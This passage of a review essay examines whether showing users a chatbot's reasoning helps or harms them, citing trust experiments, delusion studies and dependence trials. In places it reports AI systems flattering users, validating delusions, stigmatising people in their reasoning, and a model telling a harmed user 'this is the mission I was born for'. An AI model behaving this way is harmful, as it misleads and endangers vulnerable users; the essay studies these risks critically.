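Readers lowered their trust in the system only for errors they noticed. Those who noticed a planted flaw rated their trust at 1.99 out of 7 on average, while those who missed one rated it at 3.12, close to the 3.23 that people gave when the reasoning was sound.

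### What makes reasoning persuasive

People can take reasoning as a sign of competence before they examine its content. Some of Kim's participants said they had rejected answers because no explanation was given, and one felt that its absence "made the [LLM's] answer too hard to trust." This rule of thumb works reasonably well with people, since someone who doesn't know the subject will often struggle to give reasons, but a language model can produce fluent reasons for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. Kim and colleagues created their explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when they knew it was wrong.

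People who believe a system is competent tend to follow its advice. In an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between trusting the AI and following its advice. That leaves more than 80% of the variation unexplained, so a display that raises trust ratings may not change behavior by the same amount.

The effect of length is less certain. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research in which people favored longer, more detailed explanations, but in the hiring experiment three-paragraph explanations were no more persuasive than one-paragraph ones. Perhaps any coherent reason is enough to suggest that the system has thought about its answer. Fluency may matter more, since He's participants were least likely to keep their own correct answers when they could chat with GPT-4. But they could also ask it any question they liked, so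 fluency may not fully explain the result.

Checking reasoning takes effort, and people weigh that effort against what they expect to gain. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that some advice is wrong, and that following bad advice would waste an hour of their time. Checking is then worth at most 12 minutes, even if it would certainly reveal the mistake. If smooth reasoning lowers their estimate to 5%, checking is worth at most 3 minutes. Smooth reasoning can therefore discourage people from checking it.

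Most people in Kim's experiment (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarizes earlier research suggesting that people rely less on bad advice when checking is more worthwhile, and that questions which prompt them to reason for themselves help them spot flawed claims. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites similar evidence that making people think first can reduce over-reliance, although it requires more effort from them.

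### When reasoning works as a warning

Visible reasoning can also reduce over-reliance by exposing contradictions. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it also listed populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the researchers hadn't added them deliberately, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference.

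A contradiction between an AI's reasoning and its answer can also lead people to reject a good answer. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked 68 people to check facts with an AI that always showed its reasoning. In the published example, the AI correctly answers that Miami isn't on the West Coast, but the flawed version of its reasoning begins by placing Miami in California. People accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. If the other answers were also right, the flawed reasoning made people's decisions worse. The experiment shows that readers notice bad reasoning, but it doesn't test whether noticing helps them reject a bad answer.

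Sun and colleagues also added a sentence about how sure the AI was of its reasoning. People accepted 96% of answers when the AI expressed certainty, 91% when it added nothing and 84% when it expressed doubt. These sentences influenced people even though the researchers had assigned them without regard to whether the reasoning was sound. Whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay or only on request made no significant difference.

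Park's participants also reported errors more often when the reasoning sounded less certain. They reported an error in 50.4% of cases when it used words like "might" and "perhaps", and in 40.5% when it used words like "clearly" and "definitely". Agreement and trust hardly changed. A chatbot that always sounds confident would thus make its mistakes harder to find. Expressing real doubt could encourage closer reading, but it helps people choose well only if the chatbot does so more often when its advice is weak.

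People seem better at noticing a weak response when an explanation states its weakness. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) gave 21 people pairs of AI responses, one better than the other, and asked which they trusted more. They picked the better one in 84 of 300 comparisons. With truthful notes such as "The response has no traceable origin", they picked it in 165. But the researchers knew which response was worse because they had made it worse. An AI counselor would have to recognize its own bad advice before it could attach such a note.

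### When does a display do more harm than good?

Suppose 80 of an AI counselor's 100 suggestions are sound. Users who see only the replies follow 85% of the sound suggestions and 40% of the unsound ones, so they act on 68 sound suggestions and 8 unsound ones. When the developer also shows the reasoning, the rates rise to 90% and 50%, so users act on 72 sound suggestions and 10 unsound ones.

In this invented example, showing the reasoning leads users to follow four more sound suggestions and two more unsound ones. This does net harm if following an unsound suggestion hurts users more than twice as much as following a sound one helps them.

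The earlier formula for a reassuring display assumed that it raised the rate of following equally for good and bad advice. Here the rises differ. Let *s* be the rise for sound suggestions and *u* the rise for unsound ones, with *p*, *b* and *h* as before: the share of advice that is sound, the benefit of following sound advice and the harm of following unsound advice. The average outcome changes by

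*psb* − (1 − *p*)*uh*.

If the display makes people follow more unsound advice, it does net harm when *h*/*b* is greater than *ps* / ((1 − *p*)*u*). In the example, this threshold is (0.8 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.10), or 2. It would rise to 4.5 if 90 of the 100 suggestions were sound and fall to 0.75 if only 60 were. In the latter case, the display would do net harm even if following an unsound suggestion did slightly less harm than following a sound one did good. Whether the same display helps or harms people overall can therefore depend on how often the counselor's advice is sound.

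The measured changes for factual questions are more favorable than the invented ones. If an AI is right 80% of the time, Kim's figures imply that showing explanations would lead people to accept about nine more right answers for each additional wrong one. Explanations would then break even if accepting a wrong answer did between nine and ten times as much harm as accepting a right one did good. People shown sources alone, or Palod's arguments for and against, accepted fewer wrong answers, so either would bring a gain at any ratio of harm to benefit. These figures may not hold even for other factual questions, because both teams tested an AI that was wrong half the time, and people may be less watchful with one that is usually right.

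We can't calculate the two rises from the hiring experiment, because Chen, Gao and Liang report how often people agreed with the AI's recommendations without separating the right recommendations from the wrong ones. Nobody has measured the two rises for an AI counselor either.

In counseling, bad advice could plausibly do ten times as much harm as good advice does good. Good advice on how to word an apology might improve an evening, while bad advice about stopping a medication could put someone in the hospital. Showing the reasoning might be worthwhile for everyday quarrels and still do net harm when people ask about medication, self-harm or a violent partner. An average across all conversations would hide this difference.

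### Distress and questions without a right answer

The people in these experiments were calm, as far as anyone knows, and many earned money for being right. People in distress could be less likely to check the advice they get. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites earlier research in which people were more likely to skip checking automated advice when they had a lot on their minds. Someone who keeps replaying an argument presumably has less attention left for a long reasoning trace. They may also doubt their own judgment, which would make them more likely to trust the chatbot's reasoning over what they know.

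Distress could also have the opposite effect. A person deciding whether to leave a marriage has far more reason to check the reasoning than someone with 7.5 cents at stake, and someone who struggles to trust people may read it with suspicion. Without an experiment on distressed people, we don't know which effect is stronger. Either way, a mistake may do more harm when people are upset, because they might act quickly on advice they would otherwise think over.

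Advice with no checkable answer poses a different problem. Theta's claim about Brazil contained the numbers that refuted it, but if a chatbot suggests giving a partner some space, no calculation will show that this was the wrong week for it. Sources would also help less, because a study of couples in general can't settle what one particular partner needs. Some people in Łajewska and Balog's study also ignored sources when the question was a matter of opinion, and one wrote that "Sources are not needed for subjective questions".

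People also learn little about the advice from how things turn out. If a partner forgives them a week later, the advice may have worked, or the partner may have forgiven them in spite of it. Chen, Gao and Liang deliberately withheld feedback, so participants never found out which recommendations were wrong. Users of an AI counselor are often in a similar position for months.

Without an outside check, people tend to judge reasoning by whether they like its conclusion. Among Park's participants, agreement with the AI's moral verdict correlated strongly with trust (0.82), and those who agreed were somewhat less likely to report an error in the reasoning (−0.29). The correlation with reported errors doesn't show which came first, since people who noticed an error may have agreed less because of it. But it fits the concern in *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) that people may accept flattering advice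 that feels supportive but is bad for them in the long run. The user who hoped to hear that they were right to snap has little reason to look for gaps in reasoning that supports that conclusion.

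## Can reading the reasoning distress a user or reinforce a delusion?

Visible reasoning could also hurt people who get good advice, because a trace about an emotional problem is largely about the person reading it. No known experiment has shown real traces to distressed users and measured how they felt afterwards. Cox and colleagues tested displays that they had written to sound supportive or expert, rather than real traces. The available evidence is indirect and consists of studies of how models write about people, an argument from clinical findings, a series of workshops and a few user complaints.

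### Lines that could hurt

Suppose the user who snapped at their partner writes again a week later: "It happened again, I haven't slept, and I'm scared they'll leave. Please just tell me I'm not a monster." The chatbot replies that two bad evenings don't make anyone a monster and asks whether they can get some rest today. The table splits an invented reasoning trace for this reply into parts.

| Line in the trace | How a distressed reader might take it |
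|---|---|
| "User is back with the same problem. Wants reassurance." | It's talking about me as if I weren't here, and it's tired of me. |
| "Anger, then guilt, then fear of being left. Borderline traits?" | I have a personality disorder. |
| "Couples who fight like this often split up." | My relationship is over. |
| "First get them to drop the 'monster' belief." | It's trying to manipulate me. |
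| "Guidelines: no false comfort, check for self-harm risk, suggest a professional." | I asked for kindness and it looked up the rules. |
| "They're exhausted. Keep the reply short." | Probably welcome. |

Some of these lines have a harmless explanation. Models often write "the user" because chat software labels people's messages that way. A cognitive therapist would also try to loosen the belief "I'm a monster", and would probably ask about self-harm. Developers give chatbots rules for such moments. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* explains that the instructions Claude receives before a conversation include guidance on handling sensitive subjects with care, so a trace could well mention that guidance.

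The diagnosis and the prediction are harder to excuse, because the model based them on only a few sentences. It may have later dropped both, but the user has still read them.

A summary of the reasoning could leave out the diagnosis and still sound cold. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* missed the older GPT-4o's compliments after switching to ChatGPT's reasoning models. The commenter noticed the "coldness" most in reasoning summaries with phrases like "the user is aiming to". However, the commenter was talking about flattery and wasn't in distress or looking for comfort.

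Readers can also welcome a remark about their character. The woman who cried over DeepSeek's thought process had just read a guess that she deeply wanted approval.

### How models write about people

Many models overestimate distress. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (Aquilina, Li and Lin, 2026), 321 people rated the distress in 1,198 Reddit posts. Some of these raters belonged to the community a post came from, such as veterans or mothers. When community members saw little or no distress, models with downloadable weights gave the same rating only 31% to 44% of the time, and most of their errors were overestimates. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also overestimated distress in these posts, while Claude Opus 4 was more conservative. Across all the posts, raters from outside the community overestimated distress about as often as they underestimated it (18% and 19%).

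The researchers selected many of the posts for their emotional language, which may have made the models look worse. They also asked the models for ratings rather than reasoning traces. But a model that rates a bad week as a serious problem seems likely to describe it that way in its reasoning too.

Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026), who work for the online therapy company BetterHelp, examined models' written reasoning in *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*. They gave eight models short descriptions of fictitious people and asked questions such as how willing the model would be to have this person marry into the family. The models wrote out their reasoning before choosing an answer. In all eight models, stigma appeared more often in the reasoning than in the answers.

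One description, used as a control, was of a man with no mental illness who is sometimes worried or a little sad but gets along well with people. One model's response referred to his "emotional struggles" and ended with "a cautious willingness" to let him into the family. Across 42 answers about such ordinary troubles, the researchers' automated judge gave 18 stigma labels to the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.5 and 40 to 58 to that of each of the other models in the main comparison. Most labels were for treating normal difficulties as symptoms. This happened more often when the researchers told the models to act as therapists, as many counseling apps do.

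Sankar and colleagues saw models outweigh a stereotype with something else, but never saw one dismiss a stereotype as unfounded. This is their reply to the objection that considering a stereotype and rejecting it is good reasoning. One model accepted a depressed woman partly because depression is treatable, and a reader who has been depressed for 20 years could easily work out what that implies about them.

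These results probably don't give the rate for real traces. The models wrote about strangers, in a format the researchers requested, with a justification of at most 120 words. Claude Opus 4.5 was the judge and judged its own output too, so its low count is somewhat suspect, although its judgments agreed closely with a set of human-labeled examples. BetterHelp sells sessions with human therapists and may benefit from research that makes AI look bad.

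### Reading while distressed

Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Agony of Opacity* that people in severe distress need to understand an AI counselor better than ordinary chatbot users do. But they warn against simply showing these people its reasoning, which might overwhelm them or make them feel "pathologized", as if the chatbot saw them as a set of symptoms. Someone who reads "my next step is to persuade the user to shift their beliefs" could feel manipulated. The researchers compare such lines to a therapist's countertransference, which they say clinicians should reflect on privately.

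They support their broader case with clinical findings on how distress changes the way people take in information:

- People in continued distress perceive more threats around them, and can read neutral information as negative or as being about themselves.
- They find it harder to process new information and reflect on it, and easier to jump to conclusions from very little.
- In acute distress, people may more readily accept new information as fact and act on it, particularly if it seems to come from an authority.

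These findings suggest that a reader of the invented trace might overlook the question mark after "Borderline traits" and remember only the diagnosis. The reader might also be more inclined to believe it because they regard the system as an expert. Someone who would normally dismiss a chatbot's guess about their personality could then lose sleep worrying about it.

Pendse and colleagues also cite Kelly and Sharot, who found that people in a worse mood seek out more negative web pages, which then lower their mood further. A user who has found one painful line might similarly keep opening the reasoning pane to look for more.

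Pendse and colleagues argue all of this without having shown traces to anyone, and the findings they cite come from other settings. They call for interviews and experiments with people who use these services.

### A reminder in Claude's thinking

The most detailed complaint about hurtful reasoning comes from the writer Bernard Fitzgerald, in *The Long Conversation Problem*, an undated article in UX Magazine. In long conversations, Claude received a reminder to skip compliments and evaluate users' ideas critically. Claude was also supposed to avoid reinforcing users' beliefs if it noticed signs of "mania, psychosis, dissociation, or loss of attachment with reality". Users could read this reminder in Claude's visible thinking.

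Fitzgerald compares this to sitting in a restaurant and hearing the manager tell your waiter to stop being friendly and watch you for signs of problems. He writes that users felt judged and began to doubt their own thinking. One user he quotes complained that every long conversation had turned into a discussion of the reminders.

The article is a polemic. It gives no count of the users affected, and its main case involves someone discussing theories about AI rather than seeking emotional support. The instruction was reasonable, given what has happened to some people in long conversations with chatbots. But the reaction Fitzgerald describes is close to what Pendse and colleagues predicted, and a person who already fears losing their mind could find the same text much more distressing.

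Fitzgerald wants safety measures to operate where users can't see them. Hiding the measures would spare users the shock of reading the instructions, but Claude could still be checking users for symptoms without their knowledge.

### What young people asked for

Many people would object to that secrecy. Poulsen, Hickie and colleagues (2026) held online workshops with 32 Australians aged 18 to 30 for *Young people's perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence*. Participants saw or tried Mia, a mental health chatbot originally made for professionals. For each suggestion, Mia shows the user statements, criteria and research it used.

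Most participants found seeing Mia's reasoning empowering, because it let them judge whether Mia had understood them. One said of AI in general that "you can't really trust anything 100%" but still thought it important for a chatbot "to show its thought process". Another would have been annoyed to discover that clinicians could see a view of the case that the client couldn't.

Some, however, worried that if the chatbot suggested their mental health was likely to get worse, they might feel bad and give up on both the chatbot and mental health services, even if the prediction was right. They were most concerned when they imagined a chatbot detecting an immediate danger, such as frequent suicidal thoughts. The prevailing view was still that withholding information from users, good or bad, is disempowering and unethical.

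The workshops show what people think they would want, which may differ from how they would react at a bad moment. Mia's explanations are also much tidier than a reasoning trace. They give criteria and citations, and presumably contain no stray remarks about the user. Participants who liked these explanations might not have liked reading a remark such as "Borderline traits?" about themselves. At least 10 of the 32 participants were receiving treatment at the time, so the group did include people with a personal stake in the question.

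Users who want to see the reasoning can still be hurt by it. Similarly, research on therapy notes found that most patients wanted access, but a minority felt judged by what they read.

### Chatbots and delusions

Psychiatry's main diagnostic manual defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence" (quoted in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, 2026). Journalists have used the term "AI psychosis" for people who developed delusions while using chatbots. It isn't a recognized diagnosis, and *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes that most evidence comes from media stories and individual case reports. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) cites an early review that found 17 possible cases in the media, but clinicians had not validated them.

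*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the largest collection of reports so far. The Human Line Project, a support group, gathered accounts from people who believed a chatbot had harmed their mental health, or from their relatives, partners and friends. Clinicians coded 185 of these accounts and found clear descriptions of delusions in 102. In 50 of those, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Across all the accounts, 57% described social isolation, a third described the breakdown of a relationship, and four described a death by suicide.

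Everyone who filled in the form had come to report harm, and nobody verified their accounts, so the figures don't show how common such cases are or whether the chatbots caused them. Morrin and colleagues call the figures preliminary.

Their paper doesn't mention visible reasoning, and the questionnaire for relatives and friends had no question about it. We can infer little from this omission about whether traces are dangerous, because about two thirds of the reports involved ChatGPT, which shows summaries at most. In a separate collection of chat logs from people who reported similar harm, 89.5% of the chatbot's messages came from GPT-4o, which doesn't write a reasoning trace. Delusions can evidently develop in conversations with chatbots that show no reasoning, but we don't know whether showing it would make delusions more or less likely.

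### How visible reasoning might strengthen a false belief

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) describes a proposed feedback loop in which a user mentions a delusional idea, the chatbot validates it, and the user becomes more convinced and brings up a more elaborate version. Visible reasoning could speed up the loop by making the validation look like the result of an investigation.

Suppose someone suspects that their neighbors are sending them coded signals and puts the chance at 20%. The chatbot agrees with them. If they think the chatbot is twice as likely to agree when such a suspicion is true as when it is false, they should raise their estimate to 33%. Then they read its reasoning, in which the model considers coincidence, rejects it and concludes that the pattern is real. If they count this as a second, independent check of the same strength, their estimate rises to 50%.

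But the trace and the reply come from the same model and rely on the same one-sided account, so the user shouldn't count them as two separate checks on a belief. If the model would have agreed whether or not the belief was true, its agreement shouldn't have raised the user's confidence at all. This arithmetic applies to someone who still has doubts, because a full delusion no longer responds to evidence in this way.

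More reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model's replies safer. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) had newer models write the next reply in 589 conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. Setting GPT-5.4 to reason at length lowered its rate of delusional replies by only 2.6 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

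Displayed reasoning could also reinforce a user's belief that the chatbot is conscious. Morrin and colleagues found this belief in 47 of the 102 delusional cases they studied, making it the most common theme. A user who already suspects that the chatbot is conscious may see "That makes me sad" in a thinking pane as direct evidence of a mind.

### Could visible doubt help?

A trace might also weaken a false belief by showing doubts that the reply leaves out. In one conversation that Moore and colleagues replayed, a user wanted to travel the world telling people about the AI's "inception" and its autonomy. The model Qwen3.5 wrote in its trace that it was a language model and shouldn't claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense". It also treated the conversation as roleplay, although the real user had reported being harmed by chatbot use. In its reply, the model expressed no doubt and told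 the user, "this is the mission I was born for."

No user saw this trace, because the researchers generated it from an old transcript. A user who had seen it might have been startled to learn that the model was playing a role. But the trace also described the AI as "alive" through the user's love, and a devoted reader could have fixated on that. A reader who thought the AI's makers were silencing it might have taken "I shouldn't claim" as proof that they were.

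There are clinical reasons to doubt that showing users the AI's doubts about their delusions would help much. *The Dynamics of Delusion* notes that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) describes how clinicians acknowledge a patient's distress without agreeing with the delusion, and question the belief only cautiously, because a direct challenge can make the patient defensive and damage the relationship. A chatbot could follow this approach in its reply by saying that it sounds frightening to feel watched and asking about sleep. But the user would still be confronted if the reasoning shown above the reply read "User is delusional, don't confront".

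*Lost in Delusion* simulated conversations between chatbots and users with delusions, and had the chatbots write different kinds of private notes before replying. The chatbots were less likely to confirm delusions when their notes assessed whether the user was delusional and recommended how to respond, although the weaker models often misjudged who was delusional. Notes on how distressed the user was did not have this effect. About a third of the delusional cases in Morrin and colleagues' collection involved beliefs about persecution, and a person with such beliefs who read such an assessment could conclude that the chatbot was part of the plot. Hiding the note may therefore be safer than not having the chatbot write it.

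## Does apparent openness make users more dependent on the chatbot?

No experiment found so far has measured whether visible reasoning makes people more dependent on a chatbot. The worry is that visible reasoning makes the chatbot seem more caring and human, that users then grow attached to it, and that attached users turn to it instead of seeing friends or getting treatment. Researchers have tested some of these steps, but mostly by changing how a chatbot talks, not by showing or hiding its reasoning.

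Researchers have also measured dependence in different ways. Some ask people how sad they feel when a conversation ends, and others ask how much time they spend with friends. A person can be sad to lose a helpful chatbot even if using it never reduced their time with friends.

### Does visible thinking make a chatbot seem human?

In the two short experiments on displayed thinking, people who saw it rated the chatbot as more empathetic. There is less evidence on whether it made the chatbot seem more human. In the experiment by Cox and colleagues, several people who saw emotional thinking compared the chatbot to "a friend", and one wrote that the pause to think made the conversation feel "more real and human."

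The groups did not differ significantly in whether they believed that chatbots have feelings or intelligence. The researchers reported this to show that the groups were comparable. But they asked the question after both conversations, so the result is also weak evidence that two brief displays don't change what people believe about chatbots.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that displayed reasoning gives users human-like cues. A line such as "upon reconsidering the evidence, I revise that assumption" sounds like a person deliberating, so users can come to see the system as something that could make decisions for them. Whether they let it do so depends on whether they think it knows more than they do. Most of us, for example, wouldn't let just anyone calculate a drug dose, even though other people can reason too. Lack and colleagues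 therefore say that displayed reasoning does not necessarily increase deference. They did not test their argument with an experiment, and it concerns handing over judgment, not affection.

### A month with a warmer chatbot

The best evidence that a chatbot's manner can cause attachment comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The most relationship-seeking version joked, expressed emotions, claimed life experiences and showed an interest in the user, while the least was formal and distant. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions, and each person talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

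On scales from 0 to 100, people who used a warm version of the chatbot scored 6.0 points higher on sadness when conversations ended than people who used a cold one. They also scored 10.3 points higher on feeling understood and 5.8 points higher on wanting to seek AI companionship in the future. Attachment was highest with a moderately warm version, because the warmest one put some people off.

The warm versions became less appealing over time. People rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold versions in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they regard as a sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person would show this pattern. For people who also discussed emotional topics, the figure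 was one in 11. These estimates are based on changes in weekly and daily ratings and on one-sided tests, so they don't mean that one user in 11 becomes clinically dependent.

Kirk and colleagues also assigned topics at random, and the topic affected reliance more than warmth did. People who discussed emotional and personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who discussed politics, while warmth raised it by only 2.7 points. An AI counselor discusses emotional topics all the time, so it may encourage reliance whether or not it shows its reasoning. A month of emotional conversations also did not improve people's mental health, and left them slightly worse off than those who had discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations).

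It is unclear how much of this applies to visible reasoning. A thought such as "That makes me sad" expresses emotion, as Kirk's warm models did. But those models combined many such cues in the replies themselves, so the trial can't show what effect one thought above each reply would have.

The trial does help explain why short experiments might miss an effect. In a separate group of 1,506 people who talked to the AI only once, a warm version had no significant effect on the desire for AI companionship a month later. Neither short experiment on displayed thinking found a significant change in engagement or in the wish to continue. This is evidence against the chain, but people in both experiments used the chatbot for only a few minutes.

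### The MIT and OpenAI trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI (2025) measured emotional dependence directly. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, neutral voice or emotionally expressive voice) and a type of conversation (topics of their choice, daily personal prompts such as reflecting on what they were grateful for, or daily impersonal prompts).

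The dependence questionnaire measured distress at being separated from the chatbot and the feeling of needing it. After the first week, the average score was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, so most people were barely dependent. A separate questionnaire measured problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use that causes harm. The table shows how three factors related to final scores, after adjusting for earlier ones.

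| | Expressive voice instead of text | Personal topics instead of free choice | More time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Researchers, at random | Researchers, at random | The participant |
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

The figures for time are slopes, apparently per extra minute a day. People who chatted longer also socialized less with other people. These are the trial's most alarming results, but the trial didn't assign people to chat longer. A breakup in the second week, for example, might have made someone lonelier and also led them to talk to ChatGPT more, and adjusting for loneliness at the start would not correct for that.

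Even the randomized comparisons may be distorted, because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for time spent with the chatbot, which the assignment itself changed. The voice versions led people to talk longer, with an average of 6.2 minutes a day for the expressive voice compared with 4.4 for text. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT made people more or less lonely overall.

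The results suggest that a more human chatbot doesn't always create more dependence. The expressive voice sounded happier than the neutral one and users found it more empathetic, but at the same amount of use it was associated with less dependence than text. Text conversations also contained more emotional content and self-disclosure. Fang and colleagues suggest that people who read text can imagine whatever voice or personality suits them. People may do the same with a chatbot's written thoughts.

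At the end of the trial, people also answered questions about how they saw the chatbot. Those who trusted it more were more dependent on it (a coefficient of 0.13). People who felt that the chatbot was affected by their emotions and shared them were also more dependent, but people who felt that it recognized and cared about their emotions socialized more with other people. If these perceptions caused the differences, a chatbot that says "That makes me sad" may be riskier than one that says "I want to help." But these are correlations, and depending on the chatbot may have led people to trust it more.

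### Does the chatbot take the place of other people?

A chatbot can displace contact with other people even when users aren't emotionally attached to it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, using software to block more than 30 assistants. Most participants used AI mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

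Compared with the one-day group, people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely (by 0.10 standard deviations) and reported more frequent in-person contact (by 0.18). Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to an AI. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the break, although only 442 people answered that survey. Participants rated their own loneliness and knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their answers. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the trial probably left out the most dependent users.

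An AI counselor could also make friends seem less satisfying without reducing the time people spend with them. The main experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) involved 1,364 Americans. Some used no AI for the study, while the rest discussed personal matters every other day for three weeks with an AI that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. Those with the affirming AI rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They were also nearly as inclined to ask the AI for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. The time they spent with others did not change significantly.

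Feeling understood by the AI statistically explained about 59% of the shift in where people preferred to seek advice. This result is the most relevant to visible reasoning, because displayed thinking can also make people feel better understood. However, Ibrahim and colleagues randomized the AI's style, not how understood people felt, so they can't show that the feeling caused the shift. Also, a thinking pane above a neutral reply doesn't give the user the affirmation that an affirming reply does.

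The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), is observational. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship and confide in them more by the second survey. Heavier social use was associated with less in-person time with other people, which was associated with lower well-being. But the study measured social use, in-person time and well-being at the same follow-up, so loneliness or low mood could equally have led people to use the chatbot. An earlier survey of companion users, *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), found that heavier users had smaller social networks, but it also couldn't show which came first.

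An AI tool doesn't have to isolate its users, and some people may have little human contact for a chatbot to displace. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which AI companions temporarily relieved loneliness, in one case about as well as talking to a human stranger. In another experiment, texting an AI every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly assigned human peer, though the human pairs had first met briefly in person. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomized trial of Flourish, an AI well-being app. Students in both groups became less lonely over the semester, but loneliness fell faster among those who had the app.

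Even if the whole chain holds, the average effect of a display could be tiny. Emotional thinking raised overall perceived empathy by about 0.4 standard deviations in Cox's experiment. Suppose each standard deviation of perceived empathy raised attachment by 0.3, and each standard deviation of attachment cut time with other people by 0.15, which is roughly the size of the association Zhang and colleagues found for intensive use. The display would then reduce time with people by

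0.4 × 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.018 standard deviations.

An experiment would need nearly 50,000 people in each group to reliably detect an effect that small. The true effect could be larger if it built up over months, and a few users could be seriously harmed even if the average effect is small.

### Bonds with mental health chatbots

Users can also form bonds with simpler chatbots. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots*, followed 26 adults who used Woebot and Wysa for four weeks. Eighteen, some with high well-being and some with low, reported a bond or a "light bond" with at least one of the chatbots.

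The interviews suggest that a chatbot's fit with the individual user mattered more than any single design. Some people wanted to lead the conversation, while others wanted the chatbot to lead. They also cared whether they could express themselves as they preferred, whether the chatbot seemed caring, spoke informally, and gave advice that worked, and whether the conversation felt private and free of judgment. Explaining the reasons for its advice might strengthen a user's bond with the chatbot by making the advice seem more useful, even if the chatbot never claims to have feelings.

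A bond of this kind isn't necessarily a bad sign. In human psychotherapy, clients with a stronger alliance with their therapist tend to do better, and Xu and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.28 across nearly 300 studies. But the same warm feeling could help someone stick with useful exercises or stop them from calling a friend, so a questionnaire that measures only the bond can't distinguish helpful engagement from dependence.

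### People who gave up treatment

Sixth Tone's *We Need to Talk About AI* describes Wei Bo (a pseudonym), a Chinese man in his twenties who was diagnosed with depression in high school. At his lowest points he talked to ChatGPT for up to 12 hours a day, and he once had more than 100 conversations open. He fed old chats back into AI tools to have them assess his personality. He has stopped seeing doctors and feels he no longer needs his prescribed medication.

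Wei was dissatisfied with treatment before he came to rely on the chatbot, so that reliance may not be why he stopped. The specialist he had seen was condescending and dismissed his struggles as a symptom of youth. Wei now works as a photographer, has adopted a dog and considers his experience with AI largely positive. The article has no independent information about his health, so readers can't tell whether stopping treatment harmed him.

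*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview study of young adults with AI partners, describes a man who had relied on medication to cope with anxiety and exams. His AI companion helped him manage stress and suggested physical activities, and he then stopped medication and therapy. Another participant used an AI companion for support between therapy sessions. A third couldn't tell whether the companion had given the right answer or "just the answer I wanted to hear."

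AI can also damage a client's relationship with a therapist more directly. Chen Kehan, a Beijing therapist interviewed by Sixth Tone, lost a client who had given an AI the transcripts of a dozen or so sessions and concluded from its analysis that Chen didn't like her. Chen has called for a ban on AI counseling, so she is not a neutral source. Another user in the article, however, Xiao Yun, shared her depression diary with a chatbot while staying in treatment, and her doctor later reduced her medication. None of these accounts mentions visible reasoning, so they illustrate how dependence on AI might harm someone but not whether a thinking pane contributes to that dependence.

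### When users see the chatbot's plan

Showing users a chatbot's real reasoning might weaken a bond that a reassuring display would strengthen. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 people chatted for about a month with Day, a companion chatbot that spoke like a human friend and remembered earlier conversations. The researchers then showed them what had guided it: a psychological profile of them, its goals for future conversations, and instructions either to probe topics in depth or to act bored and change the topic.

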